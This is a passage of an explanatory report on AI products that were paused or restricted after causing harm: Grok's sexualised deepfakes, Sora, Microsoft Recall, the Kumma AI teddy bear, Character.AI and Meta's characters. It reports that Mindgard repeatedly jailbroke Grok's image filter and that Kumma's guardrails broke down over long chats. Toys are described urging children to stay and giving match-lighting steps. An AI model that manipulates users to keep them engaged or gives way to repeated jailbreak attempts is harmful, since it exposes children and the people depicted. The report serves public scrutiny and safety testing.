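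By June, researchers were telling WIRED that the new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). WIRED still found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women, some photorealistic, when it reviewed hundreds of public links to Grok's website. The site hid the dates and kept most pictures private, so nobody could tell how common such pictures were or how many predated the latest filters. The company removed the pictures after WIRED asked about them.

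In July, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported that the security company Mindgard could still get banned images out of Grok with repeated attempts, though Axios' own attempts failed. Mindgard had earlier done the same with ChatGPT.

None of these tests counted the harmless requests that Grok refuses. IBTimes UK notes complaints on Reddit and deepfake forums that moderation is too strict, but some presumably come from the people the filter is meant to stop. Other users may have wanted to see themselves in a swimsuit before buying it, and the January ban on X would block them too.

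### The same requests to other chatbots

Any filter will miss something, so Grok's results are easier to judge when compared with its competitors'. Reuters gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every time. If the reporters made all 98 requests to each, each one's miss rate on such requests would be below about 3 percent by the rule of thumb, compared with 67 percent for Grok in its better round.

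This comparison is stronger evidence than either of Grok's rates alone. The rivals received similar requests at about the same time and used similar technology, so xAI can't plausibly argue that such plain requests were too hard to catch.

WIRED made a smaller comparison in June, using two prompts from the material it had found. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Anthropic's Claude blocked both. Gemini blocked one but answered the other with a picture of a celebrity caught in a giant's hand. Two prompts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but they show that Google's filter had gaps as well. WIRED had earlier reported that people used ChatGPT and Gemini to put women in bikinis. Still, the rivals' filters seem to stop someone who asks once in plain words, and Grok's often didn't.

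xAI also gave its filter a harder job. OpenAI and Google keep their image tools away from explicit material in general, so their filters mostly need to recognise it. Musk said that Grok was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans". A filter for that rule must also judge whether the person is imaginary and whether they are an adult, and a realistic picture may not settle either question. xAI could have made the job easier by refusing all sexual output whenever a user uploads a photograph. This wouldn't protect a celebrity whose face the model can produce from a name, but it would protect nearly everyone else.

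### Three countries that let Grok back in

Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok, Fortune reported, with Indonesia acting on 10 January. Malaysia followed within a day and the Philippines on 15 January. All three governments said they would lift the blocks once the companies obeyed local law and added better safeguards, according to the Lowy Institute.

ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) reported on 26 January that all three countries had restored access to Grok, although Indonesia's ministry dated its decision to 1 February. Malaysia acted after confirming that the companies had added safety measures. Indonesia acted on a letter in which X promised stronger technical safeguards and limits on certain features. A senior official, Alexander Sabar, said the letter was "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervisory process"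 (BABL AI's *Indonesia Restores Grok Access Under Strict Oversight After X Commits to Compliance*). According to Marketing-Interactive, he added that the ministry would keep checking whether the measures worked and could block Grok again.

A government can confirm that a company has installed a filter without learning how much the filter misses. Reuters ran its second round of tests after Malaysia had restored access to Grok and a few days before Indonesia did, and two-thirds of the requests still succeeded. The reporters were in the US and the UK, so Grok may have been stricter in Kuala Lumpur. But each ministry could have checked that in an afternoon, with a few volunteers and a list of requests, before restoring access, when it had the most bargaining power. None of the three governments appears to have required such a test or to have published results from its monitoring since.

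The blocks probably helped push xAI and X to adopt broader restrictions. The companies announced their broadest ones four days after Indonesia acted, though many other governments were also pressing them at the time.

### What the inquiries have found

Of the larger government inquiries, only Canada's has published full findings. In June the Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, concluded that xAI and X had broken privacy law by using people's images to make sexualised deepfakes without valid consent. The companies had argued that the user who types the request is the one using the personal information. The Commissioner replied that the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it as a business, so they were accountable for what it made.

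According to the report, X's privacy assessment covered only an older image model until March 2026. xAI did not separately assess the public @Grok account because it saw the account as just another way to reach existing features. The Commissioner disagreed, since a picture in a public thread does a different kind of harm from one in a private chat. xAI had considered that bad actors might make sexual images, but rated the risk as low and did not consider what would happen if many people did so at once.

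Dufresne asked the companies to suspend the image tool until they could show that the safeguards were sufficient. "So press pause, fix the issue given the harms," he said, arguing that a pause would give them an incentive to hurry (Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). The companies refused, saying they were already taking all reasonable steps. He found that they had "not, to date, demonstrated the effectiveness" of the new safeguards, though he did not find that the safeguards had failed. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the companies, since the tool had already made millions of such pictures.

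The companies agreed to an annual independent audit, with statistics on how well the safeguards work on each of the three routes. If the auditor counts attempts and includes harmless requests, the audit could be the first proper test of the relaunched tool.

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an inquiry into X on 12 January. Three weeks later it said the inquiry did not include xAI, because the Online Safety Act limited its power to investigate images made by standalone chatbots (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026)). Ofcom could therefore examine Grok's public images on X, where the number had fallen most, but not the separate Grok website, where testers were finding the most explicit ones.

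Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the status of the case in October. Ofcom had found that some users could view pornography on X from accounts without an age check. This fault was unrelated to the main Grok reports, and X had corrected it. Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. After nine months, it had not reached a provisional decision.

The European Commission's inquiry, which began on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, was also undecided in early December. The Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of the three annual risk reports X had published under this law mentioned Grok. In one of them, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on its platform a "low risk item".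 She also cites internal documents, reported by The Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She asks whether the EU needed its new ban on undressing tools or only needed to enforce its existing rules. It may have needed to do both, since a duty to assess risks is useful only if somebody checks what the assessment leaves out.

On 23 November, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February, and its affiliates, alleging that they misled consumers about Grok's safety. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, reports that Virginia accuses the companies of seeing "a market opportunity for more profits" in weak safeguards. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports the company's response that people made the images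 at issue by deliberately breaking its terms and working to bypass its protections, and that it acted promptly to tighten those protections.

xAI had already taken this position in court. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first case against a user (Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). A user who does that is certainly to blame, but the company may be too. Reuters' reporters needed no special effort to get their pictures, which makes the explanation about determined abusers less convincing for ordinary requests. SpaceX told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal liabilities connected with Grok, so it evidently takes the risk of losing seriously.

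### Why Grok's restrictions leaked

A relaunched product can keep doing harm because the company built the guardrail badly or didn't apply it everywhere, or because no guardrail could fix the product concept.

Incomplete coverage explains much of what happened in January. The first measures covered Grok's public account but not the website or app. The app also stayed free to use after the public account was no longer free. Starting with the public account made sense because the public pictures were causing the outrage. But it meant that the most visible results improved first, so a government judging by what appeared on X would have thought the problem nearly solved.

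Bad construction explains more of what happened later. The companies said the measures covered every route from 14 January, but two weeks later Reuters still succeeded in most of its attempts. Rivals refused those requests, so a much better filter was possible. The Commissioner similarly thought that xAI could have built a safer image tool from the start at comparable cost. If the states can prove that xAI chose weak safeguards to attract users, the tool was deliberately unsafe rather than just badly built, but no court has ruled on that.

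Offering an image editor is a legitimate business, as the Commissioner accepted, but the case against two of xAI's additions is stronger. The first was a button that let anyone edit a stranger's photo, together with an account that posted the results under the original picture. The second was permission to make sexual images in the same tool that accepts photographs of real people. Either might be tolerable with a very good filter. With the filter xAI had, removing both would have been quicker and more reliable than trying to catch each bad request.

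### Sora's consent check

By contrast, when OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025, it made the use of people's faces depend on their permission. Sora made short videos with sound from written descriptions and showed them in a feed like TikTok's. To appear in one, a person first recorded a short video of themselves, turning their head and reading out numbers, so the software could check who they were. They then chose who could use their likeness: only themselves, people they approved, mutual followers or everyone. They could also see any video that included them, even an unpublished draft, and have it removed.

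This check was much stronger than anything in Muse Image, the Meta tool that covered every adult's public account by default. It also partly addressed the problem that agreeing to one picture isn't agreeing to all of them. Within a week of launch, OpenAI let people limit how others could use their likeness, for instance by ruling out political videos.

OpenAI's check blocked living public figures who had not opted in but allowed dead ones as "historical figures". Users made crude videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and Zelda Williams publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her late father, the actor Robin Williams. On 16 October OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request. It also said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to block those figures' likenesses.

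So OpenAI required consent from living people but allowed depictions of the dead unless their families opted out. It defended the difference by citing free speech interests in depicting historical figures, which is reasonable for Napoleon but less so for someone whose children are alive to see the video. OpenAI could have required permission for anyone who had died within, say, the past 50 years, though it would then have needed a way to identify heirs.

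The check also failed for some living people, including the actor Bryan Cranston, who appeared in videos without having opted in. On 20 October OpenAI expressed regret in a joint statement with him, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies, and said it had strengthened its guardrails. Reality Defender said it had got past the identity check within a day of the launch by using public footage of well-known people, though the company sells deepfake detection and had an obvious interest in saying so.

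The best-known independent figures on Sora are about false news rather than faces. In October 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked Sora for videos supporting 20 false claims. Sora produced videos for 16 of them, 11 on the first try. With only 20 claims, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. Sora put a visible watermark on its videos, but NewsGuard noted that free online tools could remove it. In a later test, NewsGuard showed chatbots videos without the watermark and asked whether they were real. ChatGPT, made by the same company as Sora, failed to recognise them as AI-made more than 90 percent of the time.

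A consent check wouldn't stop most of these videos, because a fake video of an election official destroying ballots doesn't have to show a real person. We therefore can't tell from NewsGuard's test whether the October restrictions on faces worked. A suitable test would have been to make a list of public figures, living and dead, who had not opted in, and request videos of each one several times before and after the change.

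### Why OpenAI closed Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was shutting Sora down. The evidence points more towards money and falling use as the reasons than towards a failure of the restrictions, although the announcement followed months of complaints about deepfakes.

Appfigures, a company that tracks mobile apps, estimated that Sora's monthly downloads fell from about 3.3 million in November to about 1.1 million in February. It put customers' total spending in the app at roughly $2.1 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sora was costing OpenAI about $1 million a day, so that total would have covered about two days. In October, Sora's head, Bill Peebles, had already called the economics "completely unsustainable". OpenAI explained that demand for computing power was growing and that the research team would concentrate on simulating the physical world for robotics.

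The order of events also fits a commercial decision. OpenAI responded to the complaints about King and Cranston with new restrictions and kept the app running for another five months. In December it agreed to a deal in which Disney would license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI, but the deal collapsed with the closure. OpenAI would probably not have been expanding Sora if it thought the tool was too dangerous. It also planned to keep the version for outside developers running until September, five months longer than the app.

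Safety may still have contributed indirectly. Guardrails cost money to run, and they can make a product less fun. Part of Sora's early appeal was that people could put famous characters and dead celebrities into absurd situations, and OpenAI restricted both within three weeks. Some users complained about the refusals and may have left because of them. But novelty apps often lose users anyway, and we can't tell from the download figures how much each cause mattered.

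Sora's consent check didn't cover everyone, mainly leaving out the dead, and it sometimes let through videos of living people who hadn't agreed. The concept was still workable, because friends who had agreed could keep making videos of one another however strictly OpenAI restricted videos of everyone else.

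## Recall, AI toys and companion chatbots after their return

xAI and OpenAI answered the complaints about Grok and Sora mostly with filters and stricter rules about whose picture a user could make. Some other companies that withdrew an AI product changed more than that. Microsoft rebuilt the way its Recall feature stores what it records, and Character.AI stopped offering teenagers the kind of chat it was known for. The toymaker FoloToy seems to have changed much less, and two US states have since banned toys like its talking bear for several years.

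### How Recall worked in 2024

Recall takes a screenshot of a Windows PC every few seconds, reads the text in it and lets the user search for anything that was once on the screen. Someone who half remembers a recipe can describe it and find the screenshot. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for a new class of laptops called Copilot+ PCs. It planned to turn the feature on by default, and warned that Recall would not hide passwords or account numbers.

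Recall ran on the laptop and sent nothing to Microsoft, which was meant to protect privacy. But it stored its screenshots and activity logs in unencrypted files, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft’s Recall feature raises new security concerns despite overhaul*. The security researcher Alexander Hagenah published a tool, TotalRecall, that extracted the data from those files. Microsoft paused Recall in June 2024, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*.

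Anyone who broke into a PC with Recall would have found months of its owner's activity in one searchable archive, including secrets that nobody meant to save and messages from people who had never heard of Recall. Microsoft's changes addressed some of these problems much better than others.

### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft gave a new version of Recall to volunteer testers in November 2024 and released it more widely in April 2025. Some of the changes altered the design, and others only kept certain things out of the archive.

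| Change | What it does | Design or contents |
|---|---|---|
| Off by default | Records nothing until the PC's user turns it on | Design |
| Encryption | Makes copied files unreadable | Design |
| Sign-in with Windows Hello (face, fingerprint or PIN) | Stops a passer-by from opening the archive | Design |
| Sensitive-information filter | Tries to skip screens with passwords, card numbers or national ID numbers | Contents |
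| Exclusions for private browsing and for apps and sites the user picks | Leaves those windows out | Contents |

Leaving Recall off by default probably did the most good, because a PC has no archive to steal unless someone turns Recall on. For people who do, Recall still creates an archive, though Microsoft has made it less dangerous.

In 2026 Hagenah released a new version of his tool, TotalRecall Reloaded. He argues that the weakness is now in how Recall handles data after the user has signed in, rather than in the encrypted data itself, and that an ordinary Windows account is enough to extract everything. Microsoft denies that this is a vulnerability, with some justification, since malicious software running in someone's account can usually read whatever that person can read. But most accounts don't contain a searchable record of everything their owner has looked at. Encryption therefore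 protects Recall users much better against laptop theft than against malware.

### What the filter caught and missed

One journalist, Avram Piltch, ran the best-known tests of Recall's filter, trying the preview in December 2024 and the released version in 2025. He gave examples but no miss rate, so his tests show what kinds of secrets get through but not how often.

Piltch wrote in Tom's Hardware that the preview's filter worked on the real shopping sites he visited but missed personal details in a PDF form and a text file. TechRadar noted that it also missed a web page he had built with a box labelled "enter your credit card number below". Piltch had designed these examples to test the filter, but he argued that they weren't fringe cases, since people do fill in PDF forms and paste card numbers into notes.

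In the 2025 test, the filter still failed in many cases, according to The Register's *Tested* (2025). It usually worked when words like "password" were on the screen, according to PC Gamer's *New report alleges Microsoft Recall is still screenshotting credit card numbers*. If the filter depends on such words, it is likely to recognize a shop's labeled payment page but miss a private list of logins, which the owner may not label because they already know what it contains.

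Hagenah's 2026 work examined the stored data, so it gives little evidence about whether the filter has improved. Microsoft promises only that the filter "helps reduce" how many secrets Recall stores. Its support page, *Privacy and control over your Recall experience*, adds that parts of an excluded website can still appear, for instance in the browser's history or in a background tab. The filter also has to catch a secret every time it appears, because a single miss puts the secret in the archive.

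A perfect filter for passwords and card numbers would remove this harm and leave Recall nearly as useful, since hardly anyone needs to search for a screenshot of their own credit card.

### People who message a Recall user

Only the PC's user gets to opt in to Recall. If a woman emails a friend about her divorce and the friend has Recall turned on, Recall saves a screenshot of the email when the friend opens it. The woman didn't agree to this and probably doesn't know about it. The sensitive-information filter won't help her, because it looks for data such as card numbers. Only the friend can exclude the email program from Recall.

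Recipients could already keep letters and take screenshots, and most email stays in their mailboxes anyway. Recall makes a bigger difference for things the sender expected to disappear, such as a video call or a self-deleting message, because it can save them without the recipient deciding to.

The messaging app Signal worked around Recall in May 2025 by marking its Windows 11 window as copy-protected video, which Windows keeps out of Recall. This works, but it also blocks ordinary screenshots and can interfere with screen readers for blind users. The recipient can turn the marking off, so the sender's protection still depends on the recipient's settings.

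To fully protect senders, Recall would have to leave out everything from people who hadn't agreed to be recorded, which means most emails, chats and calls. Those are some of the things users most want to search, so at least part of the harm to senders is inherent in the concept. That harm probably isn't serious enough to matter for most messages, but it could be for someone writing to a friend whose violent partner knows the friend's PIN. Microsoft could reduce the problem by leaving out messaging and video-call apps unless the user adds them, and Recall would still be able to find things like recipes and contracts.

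### The bear that explained matches

Kumma is a teddy bear with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. A child talks to it, and a chatbot answers. Its maker, the Singapore company FoloToy, used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published its tests of four AI toys on 13 November 2025. Three of them were Curio's Grok (no relation to xAI's), Robot MINI and Miko 3, according to FOX Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*. The researchers talked to the toys themselves. They raised subjects unsuitable for children to see how the toys would respond, and noted how the toys tried to keep a conversation going.

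Kumma told the researchers where to find knives, matches and plastic bags, and explained step by step how to light a match. When they brought up sex, it went into graphic detail and began "introducing new sexual concepts of its own", they wrote in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2025). Its guardrails worked at first but failed as the conversation went on, so a tester who asked each question once, in a fresh chat, might well have passed the bear.

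When the researchers said they had to leave, two of the toys also sometimes discouraged them, according to the report extract in FlowingData (2025). This got less attention than the talk about sex, but it is harder to fix with a filter, which would not normally block a sentence like "Please stay and play".

OpenAI suspended FoloToy the next day for breaking its policies. FoloToy stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit. About a week later it began putting them back on sale, after what it called "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement" of its safety modules (Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*). AFP found the bear on sale again by 28 November (Malay Mail's *Singapore‑based FoloToy’s ‘Kumma’ AI teddy bear back on sale*, 2025). It was unclear which company's model the bear now ran on. Particle.news' *AI Teddy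 Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows* says FoloToy's website listed versions of GPT-5.1, though neither FoloToy nor OpenAI had confirmed that the suspension was over.

PIRG retested the bear in December and found that it no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks. So the filters, or perhaps a newer model, fixed the reported faults. But FoloToy knew which conversations PIRG had reported, just as Anthropic knew which technique to target when it trained a classifier against the Amazon researchers' method. A retest would need long conversations about other subjects to show that the bear had become safe in general.

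### The rest of the toy shelf

In the same month, PIRG found that a talking rabbit made by Alilo also discussed sexual topics, and OpenAI said it was investigating whether Alilo was using its models (Ars Technica, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*). In March 2026, PIRG reported that more than 20 toys ran on ChatGPT's technology. Its researchers had posed as a toy company to see what checks AI developers made. They usually needed only an email address and a credit card, and could build a chatbot for a teddy bear in 15 minutes (da Costa, *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*). OpenAI can cut off a toymaker quickly after a complaint, but it doesn't seem to know every toymaker that uses its models.

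In January, Common Sense Media (2026) tested the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. All three had guardrails for sensitive topics, but 27 percent of their outputs were still unsuitable for children, including some about self-harm and drugs. The testers presumably raised such topics far more often than a child would, so the share in ordinary play is probably lower, but this is still a poor result for products made for children.

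Better filters might lower that number a lot. They would do less about the group's other objection, that the makers deliberately design these toys to create emotional attachment and then profit from it. Some makers advertise a companion that is always available but limit free use to 30 hours a month, so parents whose child has grown attached to the toy have a reason to keep paying. In *AI Toys*, Common Sense Media rates the risk to young children as unacceptable.

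An AI toy with a perfect filter for sex, drugs and knives could still tell stories or help a child practise Spanish. A perfect guardrail against attachment would hardly affect a toy sold as a storyteller, but it would ruin one sold as a best friend. Whether the harm is built into the product therefore depends on what the maker promises. In a Common Sense Media poll, more than half of parents didn't want AI toys to act as friends or give comfort, but nearly one in five did. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports that 49 percent of 1,004 parents of children up to the age of eight had bought an AI toy or were considering one.

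PIRG, a critic of the industry, accepts that chatbots could give children personal help with learning. According to The National (2025), PIRG's report cites research in which chatbots improved children's language and literacy. That benefit is real, but it comes from teaching, which a chatbot can do without asking a child to stay. Curio, which makes Grem, told Education Week that using AI with children carries "a heightened responsibility".

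### Two states suspend the sale of AI toys

California's governor signed SB 867 on 10 September 2026. It bans the manufacture and sale of toys with companion chatbots until 1 January 2031. The office of Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, said the ban would give lawmakers time to write safety rules before the toys spread. New York followed on 24 November with a five-year ban and penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Giella, 2026, *Five biggest toys banned for children in New York*). The New York ban covers talking stuffed animals, dolls and robots (King, 2026, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*). It takes effect 90 days after signing (Slashdot, 2026, *New York Bans AI Toys For 5 Years*), so shops could still sell the toys that Christmas.

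The final text of California's ban, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026), defines a toy as a physical product for play by children under 16. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship "across multiple interactions". A toymaker could therefore try to avoid the ban by selling a bear that answers questions about dinosaurs but keeps no record of the child afterwards. Courts might not accept this if the bear still acted like a friend. But if toymakers did redesign their toys this way, the ban would remove much of what Common Sense Media objects to while keeping most of what children learn from them.

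While California's bill was pending, Sameer Hinduja, who studies how young people use technology, argued that a ban would stop people from finding out whether AI toys are harmful. In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer* (2026), he writes that researchers know very little about the toys and would know about as little in 2031 under a ban. He points to Kumma as evidence that public scrutiny works, because PIRG exposed the problem and the company dealt with it.

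He is partly right about research. California's law bans making such toys as well as selling them, and it has no exemption for a university that wants to build one for a study. An exemption would be easy to add. Kumma supports his case less well. FoloToy fixed the faults only after the bear was on sale, and only because a few people at a consumer group had spent a long time talking to it. They can't do that for every toy. Their scrutiny also got rid of explicit talk, which shocks any parent who hears it. Attachment is harder to notice because it develops slowly and for a long time looks like a child enjoying a toy.

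Public Citizen's *AI is not a Toy* goes further than either state. It offers a model bill that would ban all AI toys, partly because hackers could steal recordings of children from them. The ban would presumably cover even toys that don't retain data about the child.

### Character.AI's teenagers

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters, many of them created by other users. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, they could chat for two hours a day, a limit the company would gradually lower. The company told Fortune (2025) that they would still be able to make videos and stories with the characters. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, confirms that the change applied from 25 November.

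This was a much bigger change than a filter, because the company also gave up the restricted version of its chat that it had already offered teenagers. By then several families had sued it, as Megan Garcia had after her son's death. Teenagers who take part in a story can still like a character, but they can no longer talk with it privately every night for months.

The ban works only if Character.AI can tell who is under 18. Its software estimates users' ages from their chats and other data, and adults it misclassifies as minors can prove their age with an identity document, according to Newser's *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). The day after the announcement, child-safety advocates praised the ban while others questioned the age check (Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025)). A Welsh Government guide for families, on the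 website Hwb, warns that users can easily enter a fake age on the sign-up form. At least part of the guide predates the ban, and the warning doesn't cover how well the software detects users who lie.

Nobody outside Character.AI seems to have measured how many minors its age-detection software misses. The nearest evidence is ChatGPT's age prediction, which at one point missed about 12 percent of minors. If Character.AI's software did no better, 12,000 of every 100,000 teenagers on the site would keep their chats. Some teenagers could also end up less protected than before. A 15-year-old who gave her real age used to get the restricted version, but if she now lies to keep her favourite character and the software doesn't detect it, she gets the adult one.

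In a simple, useful test, researchers could recruit a few hundred teenagers with their parents' permission, have half sign up with their real birthday and half with a false one, and record how many still had open-ended chat after a month.

### Meta pauses its characters

Meta also offers AI characters in apps such as Instagram. In August 2025 Reuters reported that the company's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Two months later Meta promised new controls that would let parents turn off their teenager's private chats with AI characters, block particular characters, and see what topics came up (Mosseri and Wang, 2025, *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*). Meta said its characters for teenagers already stuck to subjects like sport and hobbies and avoided romance.

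On 23 January 2026, before the controls were ready, Meta announced that it would pause teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version. The pause covers anyone who gave a teenage birthday and anyone Meta's software flags as a likely teenager. Fortune (2026) noted that the announcement came a few days before a trial in New Mexico over claims that Meta's platforms exposed children to sexual exploitation. Meta set no date for the new version. It said the new characters would discuss topics like sport and education and come with parental controls, which is similar to what it had said about the old ones.

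Teenagers kept access to Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Parents can't switch it off, according to *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions* (Ortutay, 2025). Meta argues that the assistant gives teenagers useful information and helps them learn, which it surely does. But people can become attached to an assistant too, as the petition to save GPT-4o showed.

Meta has since added controls to the assistant. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta AI adds additional safety measures* that in July Meta began alerting supervising parents when a teenager's chat suggested a risk of suicide or self-harm. In October it extended its supervision tools to the separate Meta AI app, where parents can see the topics of the past seven days but not the conversations, and can choose a stricter content setting (Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*). Hiding the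 conversations is a reasonable compromise, since a 16-year-old may have good reasons not to want a parent reading everything. But a parent might see "relationships" on the list without learning whether the teenager was asking about a classmate or confiding in the chatbot.

These tools help only families who set up supervision. Carrier Management (2025) cites a September 2025 report that many of Instagram's safety features for teenagers worked badly or no longer existed. That report predates the AI controls, but it is a good reason to test them independently.

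### Unsafe by design, or unsafe so far?

Common Sense Media says nobody under 18 should use AI companions. Its argument resembles the one it makes about toys. A companion chatbot is appealing because it is always available and attentive, and a lonely teenager may come to prefer it to people. A filter can stop the chatbot from discussing suicide methods, but it doesn't make the chatbot less appealing as company. If that appeal is the danger, a safer version for teenagers would have to be less of a companion.

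Meta argues that teenagers will use AI anyway and are better off with a version made for them, with their parents involved. About half of American teenagers already use AI companions regularly, according to the title of Ortutay's article. In experiments led by Julian De Freitas at Harvard Business School, adults felt less lonely after talking with an AI companion. The longest experiment lasted only a week, however, so we can infer little from them about how six months of use would affect a 14-year-old.

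The evidence of harm has gaps too. Common Sense Media mostly tests what chatbots say to its testers, not what happens to the teenagers who use them. The deaths behind the lawsuits are terrible, but they can't show how common serious harm is. On current evidence, the group's argument seems strong against romantic characters for young teenagers, for whom nobody has shown much benefit. It seems weaker against a chatbot that helps a 17-year-old rehearse a job interview, even if the chatbot has a name and a face.

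Lawmakers have begun to restrict the relationships chatbots can form with users. A New York law from October 2026 requires companies to block features such as a chatbot pretending to be a friend for users under 18 (Yanes, 2026, *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*). California's governor signed limits on chatbot sessions on the same day as the toy ban (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Both approaches would still allow a chatbot that helps with homework.

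### Removing, narrowing and screening

A change to a product can remove the source of the harm, limit who is exposed to it, or screen the product's output. Several of the companies made more than one of these changes.

| Product | Source of the harm | Removed? | Narrowed? | Screened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | A constant record of the screen | No | Yes, to people who opt in and those who contact them | Partly, for passwords and numbers |
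| Kumma | Open-ended chat with a toy that acts as a friend | No | No | Yes, for explicit and dangerous talk |
| AI toys in California and New York | The same | Yes, for the length of the bans | | |
| Character.AI | Open-ended chat with a character | Only for users it recognises as minors | Yes | |
| Meta's characters | The same | Only for users it recognises as teenagers, until the new version | Yes | Planned limits on topics |
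| Meta AI | Open-ended chat with an assistant | No | No | Yes, with alerts to some parents |

Character.AI's ban on minors looks better than screening, but that depends on who gets past the age check. As an invented example, suppose 100 teenagers would come to harm from using a companion chatbot. A filter that prevents half of the harm leaves 50. An age check that misses 12 percent of minors leaves 12, if the vulnerable teenagers are no better at evading it than the rest. They may well be better at it, because the most attached users have the most reason to lie, but the ban still does better than the filter if fewer than half of the 100 get past it. The companies haven't published how much harm their filters prevent or how many vulnerable teenagers get past their age checks.

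For the toys, the difference is mainly timing. FoloToy's filter could be ready in a week because it didn't change the toy's friendship with the child. A toy redesigned to avoid forming a friendship may take years to develop and might sell badly.

Recall's opt-in works well for people who never turn the feature on, and it doesn't require software to guess who they are. Microsoft narrowed the group that Recall records, but that group still includes many people who were never asked, because the opt-in doesn't protect people whose friends, doctors or colleagues turn the feature on.
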